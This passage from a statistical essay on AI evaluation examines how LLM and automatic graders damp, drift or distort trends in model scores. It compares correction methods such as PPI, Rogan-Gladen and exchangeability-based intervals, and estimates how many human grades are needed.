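| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | −3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | −5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | −7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | −10.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | −8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | −17.7 |

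From the first model to the last, the human score rises by 50.6 points and the automatic score by 30.6, a ratio of 0.60. A line fitted through all eight pairs of scores has a slope of 0.70. On that line, the automatic score is about 15% when the human score is zero and 85% when it is 100%, almost exactly as for the running example's grader.

Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap "benchmark drift" and attribute it to a change in the images. The detector was trained on older photographs and can miss objects in newer models' images that people recognise easily. In one example, it correctly identifies the dining table in Stable Diffusion 2.1's image but labels the table in Bagel's image a bench.

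The scores alone don't show that the grader got worse, because a grader with fixed error rates would also fall further behind as the true score rose towards 100%. When GenEval came out, its grader agreed with people on 83% of images, which implies considerable damping. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both fixed at 85%, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image would be expected to score about 80%, which is 13 points too low. Its actual score was almost 5 points lower still, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce with 553 images. Ordinary damping could therefore explain most of the gap, but some newer models may lose more points than damping alone would cause.

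The flattening also hid that the benchmark had become too easy. When the models received expanded versions of the prompts, people gave the last four in the table scores of 94.8 to 96.7%, but the automatic grader gave them only 79.6 to 87.2%. A developer relying on the automatic scores would have seen much more room for improvement than there was. *EPIC* (2026), a later paper on image generation, treats the original GenEval as secondary evidence for this reason.

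### Compressed scales in language-model judges

There seems to be no published study that compares the trend in a language model's grades of text with the trend in human grades over several generations of AI systems. The available evidence is indirect because it concerns how language models spread their scores over a set of answers at one time.

One of the clearest audits used the clock drawing test, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several language models score 597 drawings, about 100 at each level. GPT-5 was within one point of the reference score 92% of the time, but it avoided both ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a reference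 score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100.

Some compression is unavoidable on a 0-to-5 scale, because graders can only err upwards on a 0 and downwards on a 5. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on scored drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle of the scale on 34% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the trained model. The slope of GPT-5's scores against the reference scores was only 0.05 lower than the trained model's, though this difference was statistically significant. So most of GPT-5's extra compression was at the ends of the scale.

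How much the grader dampens a trend therefore depends on where the systems fall on the scale. GPT-5's average score was at least 0.7 for drawings that deserved a 0 and at most about 4.0 for those that deserved a 5, so the difference between its averages was no more than two-thirds of the true difference. Its errors were smaller and more balanced in the middle of the scale. It gave top marks to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 but to only 22 that deserved a 5. If systems improved from typically deserving a 4 to typically deserving a 5, the share of top marks from such a grader could even fall.

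Adding scored examples to the prompt helped only partly. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 thirty of them, five for each level, the share of 5s it recognised rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. They also removed medical language from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, but grading got worse, and only 5% of the 5s received a 5. Scores for a second set of 386 drawings, from Thailand, showed the same compression.

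Essay grading gives a more direct estimate of the slope. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several automatic judges score 258 essays by learners of English on six traits, each from level 1 to 5. For each one-level rise in the human label, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels. The judges also underrated stronger essays by more. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the weakest group of essays 0.59 levels too low and the strongest group 1.09 levels too low.

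Noise in the human labels explains part of this compression. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared one human rater with the other, the slope was also only 0.50, because random errors in the horizontal variable flatten a line. The label averages two raters, so it is less noisy. If the raters' errors are independent, an unbiased person with the same amount of noise would show a slope of about 0.67 against that average. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 gives damping factors of roughly 0.43 to 0.66, so the compression is less severe than the raw slopes suggest but still considerable.

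The essays also show that a single average correction can make a grader look better than it is. Adding one level to every score from Gemini 3.8 Flash doubled its exact agreement with the human labels from 29.8% to 59.6%, compared with 51.4% for a human rater. But the slope stayed the same, apart from a small effect at the top of the scale, so the corrected grader would flatten a trend about as much as before.

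Other studies report compression near the top of the scale. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which evaluated health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, two language-model judges gave average scores close to the maximum, while people gave lower and more varied scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 12 judge models. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a higher score only 50.1% of the time, partly because it often gave both responses the same score. In an extreme case from *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge gave all 15 model-written solutions the same score on some dimensions.

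Some judges exaggerate differences instead. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rewrote code that a program had recovered from compiled software. Both a human rater and a language-model judge preferred the rewritten version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. Almost all the disagreement was about the raw code. The test was small, with one rater and 20 pairs, but if a judge scored the work of the earliest systems in a series much lower than people did, the trend would look too steep.

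### Which score looks compressed?

Human scores can also appear more compressed than machine scores. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used a language-model judge to score, from 1 to 5, how unfairly chatbots treated users of different sexes, races or religions. They then had people score the same cases and kept the results of 47 participants. When they grouped the cases by the judge's score, the average human score varied less across the groups than the judge's did. People scored the mildest cases higher than the judge did and the more serious ones slightly lower.

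Staab and colleagues attribute this partly to participants reading short summaries instead of the full answers. The grouping probably contributed too. Suppose two graders use equally wide ranges of scores and their scores have a correlation of 0.7. If the answers are grouped by one grader's score, the other grader's average scores will span a range only 70% as wide, whichever grader is used for the grouping. Only grouping by human grade estimates the damping factor, which describes how the machine grade changes when the true grade changes. The result from Staab and colleagues is therefore not evidence that their judge would flatten or steepen a trend.

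### From a compressed scale to a flattened trend

Compression within one set of answers also flattens the trend across releases if answers with a given human grade get the same average machine grade in every release. If that average rises by β for each extra point of human grade, the trend in machine grades is β times the trend in human grades, so β is the damping factor, like *k* in the wealth maps.

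The condition can easily fail. Suppose the average human grade rises by 0.3 points per release on a five-point scale, and β is 0.5. The machine average should then rise by 0.15 points per release. But if each new release's writing style also adds another 0.2 points to the machine grade, regardless of quality, the machine average rises by 0.35 points, slightly more than the human average. Anyone who checked the grader on a single release would still find a compressed scale. The added amount could also be negative, for example if the grader fails on stronger models' work, and the trend would then be even flatter than β implies.

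So it is reasonable to expect a language-model judge to flatten a trend, since many judges compress their scales and other changes won't necessarily offset this. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the tests on software patches are a reason not to assume its direction.

A direct test on text would also need people to have graded all releases by the same standard, which is hard to ensure if they grade each release when it comes out. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that for 17 of 18 unchanged models, people voting on pairs of answers became more likely over time to call both answers bad. The average rise was 1.4 percentage points a month, or about 17 points a year, which is enough to hide a good deal of real progress. Subtracting the monthly changes seen in other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

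Human graders' standards can also loosen over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, and the second set scored 0.29 points higher. But an unchanged human-written idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second wave, so the apparent progress disappeared. The studies of patches and images largely avoided this problem by collecting human judgments of old and new models within the same study. An evaluator can do the same by mixing answers from earlier releases into each new round of human grading.

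*GDPval* already has expert comparisons for several OpenAI models and a grader trained to predict those comparisons. Running the grader on the same work and comparing its slope with the experts' slope could provide a first test on professional documents and would require few new human grades.

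## What happens when the grader's errors change from one model to the next?

*Grader drift* is a change in the grader's error rates from one release or period to the next. It can happen even if the grader itself stays the same, because newer systems may make mistakes that are harder for it to detect. Constant error rates can only shrink a trend in pass rates, but drift can create a trend, hide one or reverse it.

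Suppose the developer in the running example makes no real progress, so the true pass rate stays at 20%. As before, the grader passes 29% of release A's answers, including 120 of the 800 bad ones. A later release gives just as many bad answers, but they look more convincing, and the grader's specificity falls from 85% to 70%. The grader now passes 240 of the 800 bad answers, and the machine pass rate rises to 41%. If the grader's error rates had stayed constant, this 12-point rise would have required a real improvement of 17 points.

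For any two releases, the change in the expected machine pass rate is

damping factor × true change + new pass rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − new pass rate) × change in specificity,

where the damping factor and "true change" are measured from the older release.

| Effect of the drift | True pass rate | Change in the grader | Machine pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a trend | 20% → 20% | Specificity 85% → 70% | 29% → 41% |
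| Cancels the damping | 20% → 35% | Specificity 85% → 78% | 29% → 44% |
| Hides a trend | 65% → 80% | Sensitivity 85% → 72% | 60.5% → 60.6% |
| Reverses a trend | 65% → 80% | Sensitivity 85% → 65% | 60.5% → 55% |

When drift cancels damping, the measured gain of 15 points is correct only by luck. An evaluator who corrected for the damping alone, dividing the gain by 0.7, would get a worse estimate of 21.4 points.

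In this formula, a drop in specificity has the most effect when most answers are bad. If specificity fell steadily from 85% to 70% over five releases whose true pass rate stayed at 20%, it would create a false upward trend of 3 points per release. The same fall over the original series, where the true pass rate climbs to 80%, would raise the measured slope only from 10.5 to about 11.3 points per release, because the later releases give few bad answers. A drop in sensitivity has the most effect when the true pass rate is high.

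### Lower agreement on stronger models

Weak systems often fail in obvious ways, such as leaving out part of the task. If stronger systems fail because of a single wrong assumption in an otherwise polished document, a grader that relies on surface features will miss more of their failures. Similarly, some of the later patches in METR's study passed the tests but failed the maintainers' review.

GDPval's automated grader offers some evidence from professional documents. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two scores, so a tie against a clear preference counts as half. The agreement rates of 66 and 71% mentioned earlier are rounded from 65.7 and 70.8%, which were measured this way over three runs of the grader. They exclude 12 of the 220 tasks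 because the grader often could not grade them or seemed likely to grade them unreliably.

Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. But agreement can fall as models improve even if the grader's error rates stay the same. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a rule that always chose the human's work could have agreed with them up to 87.5% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of its comparisons, the same rule could have agreed with them at most 61% of the time.

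The gap between the grader's agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with each other is more informative. The grader came closest to the experts on models from other developers and agreed with them less on capable OpenAI models. The grader uses GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect the result to evidence that language models favour their own answers. That is plausible, but a lower agreement rate does not show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh. OpenAI's published trend on GDPval is based on grades from human experts, so this problem does not affect it.

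### Preference for a model's own family

Estimates of self-preference vary in both size and direction. *UDA* (2025) compared how different judges rated the same answers on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Relative to the other judges, some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90%, and others underrated theirs by as much as 38%. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found smaller differences when large models judged smaller ones from the same family. The Gemma and LLaMA judges gave their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges did, while the Qwen judge gave its family a win rate 2.8 points lower.

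Some of this could be accurate, since a strong model's answers may deserve higher scores. After adjusting for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) still found that the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models in their families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding that judges favour models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from another developer may not remove the bias.

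Self-preference distorts a trend mainly when it affects some releases more than others. Suppose the developer in the running example builds releases D and E on a model from the judge's family, and the judge scores both 3.8 points too high. The slope then rises by about 1.1 points per release. The slope would also rise if each new release resembled the judge more than the last.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) is the strongest evidence against a general preference for one's own work. Ten language models scored sets of story requirements that the models had selected from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the judges did not know who had made each selection, their self-preference disappeared, and after controls for quality and judge severity, they scored their own selections slightly lower than others'. Judges gave a selection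 a higher score when it was labelled as their own and a lower score when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it.

Writing style is harder to remove from answers than model labels are. If a judge rewards a style that later releases share, the trend will be too steep whether or not the judge recognises the style as its own. An evaluator with human grades for every release can correct this bias without knowing its cause. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the judge's scores for its own answers minus trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers. With human grades as the gold judgments, this difference is the PPI correction term with its sign reversed, so correcting each release separately also removes self-preference.

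Using several judges is a weaker remedy. Averaging reduces errors that differ between judges, but Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE* that judges also share errors, for example because they all reward long answers or learned from similar data. If three judges each became 12 points more lenient towards the same convincing failures, their average would rise by 12 points. Zhao and colleagues try to separate quality from these shared influences without human grades, and their method reduced error by up to 27% on public benchmarks. One version assumes by default that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. That assumption could fail for a set of answers that are all equally persuasive to language models, and one alternative they suggest is to use a small set of human ratings.

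### Answers chosen to pass the grader

A developer can cause drift by using the grader to improve the system. Suppose a new version of release A writes four answers to each question and submits one that the grader passes, if there is one. Each answer has a 29% chance of passing, so if the four are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.71⁴, or about 75%.

This selection improves the answers. Of the answers the grader passes for release A, 59% are good, compared with 4% of those it fails, so the true pass rate rises from 20% to about 45%. But if the same grader scores the submitted answers, the machine pass rate rises from 29% to 75%, a gain of 46 points compared with a true gain of 25. Selection has removed most of the bad answers that the grader can detect, so the grader's specificity on the submitted answers is only about 44%.

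Patwardhan and colleagues used this kind of selection in one experiment, in which a GPT-5 grader picked the best of four documents and human experts measured the results. GDPval's automated grader, which also uses GPT-5, might have shown a larger gain.

Training a model on the grader's verdicts should have a similar effect, because it also rewards bad answers that the grader passes. The size of the effect is hard to predict, and no published work seems to have measured how much it has steepened a trend.

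### A change in the grader's prompt

Evaluators also cause drift when they replace a grader with a newer model or edit its instructions. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested a small change of this kind. A video model answered questions about short clips, and a judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, accepted or rejected each answer after comparing it with a reference. The judge's prompt had four versions, each containing four worked examples with verdicts. One version had three acceptances and one rejection, one had the reverse, and two were balanced.

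On the full test set of NExT-QA, a video benchmark, measured accuracy was 82.2% when most of the examples showed an answer being accepted. It averaged 55.4% with the other three sets of examples, a difference of 26.8 points. On a second benchmark, MSVD-QA, the difference was 15.6 points. The video model also received the examples in these runs, so its answers could have changed, not only the grades.

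A smaller test avoided this problem by using the same 200 answers for all four prompts. Two people graded each answer, and another language model settled their disagreements. The sensitivity, specificity and damping factor below come from the published error counts for NExT-QA.

| Verdicts in the examples | Judge's pass rate | Human pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Damping factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
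| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 56.5% | 73% | 62% | 0.36 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 63% | 54% | 0.17 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 68% | 62% | 0.30 |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 56.5% | 94% | 24% | 0.18 |

The mostly accepting examples raised the judge's pass rate to 29.5 points above the human rate, while the mostly rejecting ones caused no comparable drop. With the other three prompts, the judge's average was close to the human average, but its damping factor was at most 0.36. An evaluator who checked only the average would have approved a judge that fails to register about two-thirds or more of any real progress.

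Skewed examples in the grader's prompt can raise or lower a trend, depending on when the evaluator changes the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that such examples can create apparent gains but not apparent losses, which may be true of a single score. But if the prompt had mostly accepting examples for the early releases and balanced examples for the later ones, the later releases would look worse. In the running example, every 10 points of extra leniency from release D onwards would add 3 points per release to the slope, and the same leniency for A and B alone would subtract 3.

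The study tested only one small judge and one set of mostly accepting examples, which also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other graders. But the choice of examples can matter even without a deliberate skew. With a single example in the prompt, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53 to 71% across five random choices, although the video model also saw the example in these runs.

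Regrading every release's stored answers with the same prompt and grader version is a simple fix for drift caused by changing either one. It doesn't fix drift caused by changes in the answers from one release to the next.

### Correcting a new model with old human grades

Developers often publish a new model before anyone has graded its answers by hand. The evaluator may have human grades for older models and want to use them to correct the new model's machine score. Whether this works depends on what stays the same between the old models and the new one.

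A PPI correction term estimated on an earlier model still works if the average gap between human and machine grades stays the same, while Rogan-Gladen error rates from an earlier model still work if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Steady progress across models usually changes the average gap, even when sensitivity and specificity don't change.

Suppose people have graded release D but not release E. The machine underestimates D's pass rate by 4.5 points, so we add 4.5 points to E's machine pass rate of 71%. This gives 75.5%, but the true rate is 80%. The estimated gain from D to E is still the machine's 10.5 points, as it is with a pooled correction. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the error rates from D, gives the correct 80%.

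The tuned version of PPI does worse. If the evaluator uses λ = 0.6 and takes both the human average and the labelled machine average from D, the estimate for E is 65 + 0.6 × (71 − 60.5), or 71.3%. Normally λ multiplies a difference that is zero on average. With old labels it multiplies real progress, so any value below 1 shrinks that progress further.

Rogan-Gladen divides by the damping factor, so it enlarges any change caused by drift. The table shows the results of applying both old corrections to the earlier cases of drift.

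| True pass rate | Change in the grader | New machine pass rate | With the old PPI term | With the old Rogan-Gladen rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% → 80% | None | 71% | 75.5% | 80% |
| 20% → 20% | Specificity 85% → 70% | 41% | 32% | 37.1% |
| 20% → 35% | Specificity 85% → 78% | 44% | 35% | 41.5% |
| 65% → 80% | Sensitivity 85% → 72% | 60.6% | 65.1% | 65.1% |

In the second row, both methods show an improvement that did not happen, and Rogan-Gladen shows a larger one. In the third row, the old PPI term gives the correct answer because the drift happens to cancel the damping, which keeps the average gap at −9 points. In the last row, neither method detects any of the improvement.

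### Does Rogan-Gladen survive distribution shift?

Lee and colleagues claim that PPI and similar methods become biased under distribution shift (a difference between the labelled answers and the answers being scored), while their Rogan-Gladen estimator does not. Their main evidence is a simulation in which they fixed the true accuracy of the scored answers at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled ones from 25% to 75%. The judge's sensitivity stayed at 90% and its specificity at 70%. Only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

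The result is correct for this kind of shift, and the size of PPI's bias follows from the damping factor:

bias of PPI = (1 − damping factor) × (accuracy of labelled answers − accuracy of scored answers).

The damping factor here is 0.6, so the PPI estimate is 10 points too low when the labelled answers are 25% accurate and 10 points too high when they are 75% accurate. In trend estimates, the labelled answers usually come from older and weaker models, so the new model's estimated score will be too low.

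But the simulation holds the judge's error rates fixed, as Rogan-Gladen requires. A simulation that held something else fixed could favour another method. In the earlier case, 85% of the answers the grader passes and 15% of those it fails are good in every release. If the machine pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, the true pass rate therefore rises from 50% to 71%. Reusing the old PPI term gives 80%, which is 9 points too high, and reusing the old Rogan-Gladen rates gives 93%, which is 22 points too high.

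Lee and colleagues also describe PPI's condition too narrowly when they say that PPI needs the same share of good answers in both sets. Their own comparison of the methods lists a different condition, that the difference between human and machine grades has the same distribution in both sets. A change in the pass rate breaks this condition when error rates are constant, but when they drift, the average difference can stay the same while the pass rate changes, as in the third row of the table above.

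The claim is therefore true for label shift but not for distribution shift in general. It also matters only when the evaluator reuses labels across releases, because a random sample of each release's answers comes from the same distribution as the answers being scored.

The image scores from Kamath and colleagues allow a small test on real models. Fitting a line through the automatic and human scores of older models gives a rough version of Rogan-Gladen, because the slope of the line estimates the damping factor. The average gap between the two scores gives a PPI-type correction. Calculated from the six older models, and then from seven, the two corrections predict the human scores of the two newest models as follows.

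| New model | Human score | Automatic score plus the average old gap | Automatic score corrected with the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 86.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 81.6% | 84.8% |

For Qwen-Image, the Rogan-Gladen correction, which assumes constant error rates, works almost perfectly, while correcting by the average gap leaves the score 5.5 points too low. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, both corrections fail, by about 8 and 11 points. Two models are too few to settle which correction is better, but they suggest that Rogan-Gladen is the better default for reusing old grades and that it can still fail badly on the next model.

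Lee and colleagues suggest partly correcting for drift by estimating the grader's error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones. Suppose a grader's specificity is 90% on short answers and 70% on long ones. If a quarter of the bad answers are long in an old release and three-quarters are long in a new one, the grader's overall specificity falls from 85% to 75%. Correcting the two groups separately would remove the effect of this change. However, this method requires enough human grades in each group, and it can't correct for differences the evaluator hasn't thought to measure.

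### Treating past errors as a sample

An evaluator could use the whole range of past errors instead of assuming that the new model's error equals an old one. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) formalizes this idea as a method. For each past model, the evaluator calculates the gap between the human and machine scores. The new model's gap is unknown, but the method treats it as one more draw from the same population.

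This is justified if the models are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The new model's gap is then equally likely to have any rank among all the gaps, from smallest to largest. With 73 past models, the evaluator gets the ends of a 90% interval by adding the third-smallest and third-largest past gaps to the new model's machine score. Adding the average past gap instead gives a single best estimate.

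The method does not assume that the grader is accurate. A poor grader produces a wide range of gaps and therefore a wide interval. However, a 90% interval requires at least 19 past models. With only four, the range from the smallest to the largest gap would contain the new model's gap 60% of the time, even if the condition held.

Tan and Zrnic tested the method on 280,737 comparisons from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Each comparison had a human vote and a vote from a reward model, which Arena trained to predict people's preferences. They held out each of 73 models in turn, used the remaining models as the history, and checked whether the interval contained the held-out model's win rate in the human votes. The intervals were meant to do so 90% of the time.

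| Method | Models whose human win rate fell inside the interval | Median width |
|---|---|---|
| Treating machine votes as human votes | 19% | Not given |
| Interval for the win rate in the human votes | 91.8% | 3.2 points |
| Interval for the underlying win rate | 100% | 6.7 points |

The last interval is wider because it also allows for chance error in the human votes. The width of 3.2 points shows that the gaps were similar for all but a few models, so drift on Arena must have been modest in absolute terms. This would be very good for anyone who wanted a quick estimate of a new model's win rate.

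But it is not yet a test of forecasting. When Tan and Zrnic held out an older model, its "history" included newer models, which an evaluator scoring a newly released model would not have. In a second test, they held out only the 30 most recently published models and estimated a different measure of strength. The intervals contained the human result for 93.3% of them, but each model's history still included the other 29, some of which were newer.

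They did use earlier opinion surveys to forecast later ones, with a language model playing the respondents. Intervals based on errors from the 2016 American National Election Studies contained 97% of the 2020 results, compared with a target of 85%. Their median width was almost 30 points on a 100-point scale. For presidential approval, intervals based on errors from ten earlier surveys contained all eight results from the last two. These forecasts are encouraging, but public opinion moves up and down, while AI models' scores mostly go up.

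### Steady progress and exchangeability

In the running example, the gaps between human and machine scores for releases A to D are −9, −4.5, 0 and +4.5 points. The gap for E is higher still, at +9, because damping makes the gap grow with the true pass rate. Correcting E's machine score by the average past gap gives an estimate of 68.8%, and using the range of past gaps gives an interval from 62% to 75.5%. The true pass rate of 80% is outside that interval, even though the grader's error rates have not changed.

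Real drift can add to this. In the image scores, the two newest of the eight models have the two largest gaps. If the order were random, that would happen one time in 28.

Tan and Zrnic acknowledge that exchangeability is a substantial assumption, but suggest it may be natural for AI models from the same or a similar family. Models from one family probably share a style, which should keep some of the grader's errors stable. But each release is also meant to be better than the last, which is a reason to expect the newest model's gap to be at one end of the range.

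The 90% guarantee is also an average over models drawn at random from the population, but an evaluator following a trend cares most about the newest model. On Arena, the narrower intervals missed 6 of the 73 models, which is 91.8% coverage. If all six had been among the ten newest models, coverage for those ten would have been only 40%.

A weighted version of the method gives more weight to past models that resemble the new one. Its guaranteed coverage falls by a penalty that depends on how much the distribution of gaps would change if the new model swapped places with a past one. Giving recent models more weight can reduce this penalty. But the evaluator cannot calculate the penalty without knowing how the new model's gap is distributed, and if the gaps rise steadily, it can be large enough to leave no guaranteed coverage.

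It might be better to remove the damping first by correcting every past release with one pair of Rogan-Gladen error rates. The evaluator could then treat the remaining errors, instead of the original gaps, as the sample. In the running example, those errors average zero for every release, so steady progress would no longer be a problem. The method would still fail if the grader kept getting worse on newer models.

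Misleading past gaps can still distort the result even when humans grade a few of the new model's answers. Tan and Zrnic propose calculating one interval from the new human grades and another from past gaps, then keeping only the overlap. With 40 human grades of release E, a typical 95% interval would run from about 68 to 92%. Its overlap with the interval from past gaps runs from 68 to 75.5%, which looks more precise but excludes the true 80%.

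## How many human grades are needed, and which answers should people grade?

Old human grades may not fit a new model, so an evaluator normally needs some new ones for every release. A learned grader reduces the number, and a simple formula gives the saving. With tuned PPI, *n* human grades are as precise as

*n* × 1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human grades would be on their own. *N* is the number of answers that the machine graded, and ρ is the correlation between human and machine grades on individual answers. For pass/fail grades, ρ² depends on the damping factor *d*, the true pass rate *p* and the machine pass rate *m*:

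ρ² = *d*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

At release C of the running example, both pass rates are 50%, so ρ² is 0.7², or 0.49, and 40 human grades combined with the machine grades give an estimate as precise as about 75 human grades alone would. At A and E, ρ² is 0.38, and 40 human grades are equivalent to about 63. For the slope, the 200 human grades are equivalent to about 325.

Adding more machine grades would hardly help. If the machine graded a million of C's answers instead of 1,000, the 75 would rise only to 78. To estimate the trend much more precisely, the evaluator therefore needs more human grades. Reducing the standard error of the slope to 1 point per release would take about 870 human grades without the machine, or about 560 with it.

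The saving also changes with the pass rate, even if the grader's error rates don't. If 5% or 95% of a release's answers were good, the same grader would still match human grades 85% of the time, but ρ² would be only 0.15. Combining 40 human grades with the machine grades would then give about the same precision as 47 human grades alone.

### How good does the grader have to be?

Arawjo checked the formula in simulations with 1,000 machine-graded items, measuring how many human labels a test without machine grades would need to detect a difference as reliably as the corrected test. At a ρ² of 0.4, it needed 1.57 times as many human labels on average, and the lowest estimate was 1.36. At 0.6, it needed about 2.3 times as many. At 0.2, the formula predicts roughly 1.25 times as many, but the average in the least favourable setting was only 1.06. Arawjo therefore recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4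 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to justify using.

By this rule, the running example's grader is good enough at B, C and D, borderline at A and E, and not good enough for a release with 5% good answers. The error rates of Grayzel's three inexpensive proof graders imply a ρ² of about 0.40 to 0.50, so they would barely qualify.

The lower threshold may be too strict when human grades are very expensive. If each grade takes an hour, a multiplier of 1.2 on 40 grades saves about eight hours of expert time per release, while the machine grades would cost about $160 at most at Grayzel's prices. It is also hard to tell which side of a threshold a grader is on. With 40 human grades from release C, the estimate of ρ has a standard error of about 0.11, so the estimated ρ² could easily fall anywhere from 0.25 to 0.85.

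Arawjo's software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and the accompanying advice is to collect at least 30 per condition, which here means per release. The cutoff of 15 is a choice based only loosely on the simulations, where it was hardest at that sample size to control false findings without losing the ability to detect real differences.

### When there are very few human grades

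Tuned PPI is guaranteed to be at least as precise as human grades alone only when the labelled sample is large. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Auto-Evaluation with Few Labels through Post-hoc Regression*, tested it on small samples. They used over 50,000 answers from several language models, which people had marked as refusals or not. For each sample size, they estimated the refusal rate 350 times from a small human-labelled sample and 1,000 machine labels.

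On the full dataset, tuned PPI was more accurate than human labels alone. For individual language models, its effect ranged from reducing the average error by roughly 30% to increasing it by as much as 20%.

Eyre and Madras suspect that the tuning weight λ caused the failures. A few human labels give only a rough estimate of the covariance in its formula, and dividing by the variance of the machine labels magnifies the error when that variance is small. In the two cases they compared, the variance was twice as large where the method worked as where it failed. A series of releases could have this problem at both ends, where an accurate grader fails or passes almost every answer. Those releases have the most influence on the slope.

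One of their remedies, *ridge regression*, adds a positive constant to the denominator, which pulls λ towards zero. Another fits an S-shaped curve that converts machine labels into predicted human ones. Where ordinary tuning did worse than human labels alone, both remedies did about 10% better. Pulling λ towards zero does not damp a trend the way shrinking the pass rates does.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated exactly when estimating λ costs more than it gains. If the grades follow a normal distribution and machine grades are practically unlimited, tuned PPI beats human grades alone only when

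ρ² > 1 / (*n* − 2).

The required ρ² is 0.08 with 15 human grades and 0.03 with 40. A completely useless grader would increase the mean squared error by 7% with 15 grades and by less than 3% with 40. The paper finds a similar condition for binary labels.

These penalties are much smaller than the 20% Eyre and Madras found. One likely reason is that Mani and colleagues treat the variance of the machine grades as known, while Eyre and Madras fitted λ to the labelled data. An evaluator with 1,000 machine grades per release can calculate the variance from all of them, and probably should. Mani and colleagues found that even then, using the same labels both to choose λ and to calculate the standard error tends to make confidence intervals too narrow.

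### A judge no better than the model it judges

A better judge saves more human grades, but the newest models are often at least as capable as the available judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit for this situation in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives good answers, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at most 2. The judge therefore saves at most half of the human grades, however many answers it grades.

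For example, suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge grades 90% of them correctly, making 100 mistakes. Even if the judge fails all 100 bad answers, it must also fail 100 good ones, so half of its fails are wrong. Its ρ² is then only 0.44, the highest possible with 100 mistakes.

The proof assumes that grades are pass/fail and that people grade a random sample of answers. It covers every estimate that uses only the grades for the model being evaluated and is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes. If judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, the judge's agreement rate and the model's score both measure ability, which is why Dorner and colleagues compare them.

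The same limit holds for weak models, because passes and fails can be swapped. If people mark 80% of a model's answers as fails and the judge agrees with them no more than 80% of the time, ρ² is at most 0.5. So the limit applies to any judge that agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than a rule that gives every answer the more common verdict. The running example's grader does better than such a rule at all five releases, but its multiplier is still below 2. For a sixth release with 90% good answers, the limit would apply and the multiplier would be 1.3.

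A judge with a high agreement rate may not reduce the number of human grades needed. If 90% of the answers are good and a judge passes 90% of all answers at random, it agrees with people 82% of the time and has no average bias, but its grades don't help because its ρ is zero.

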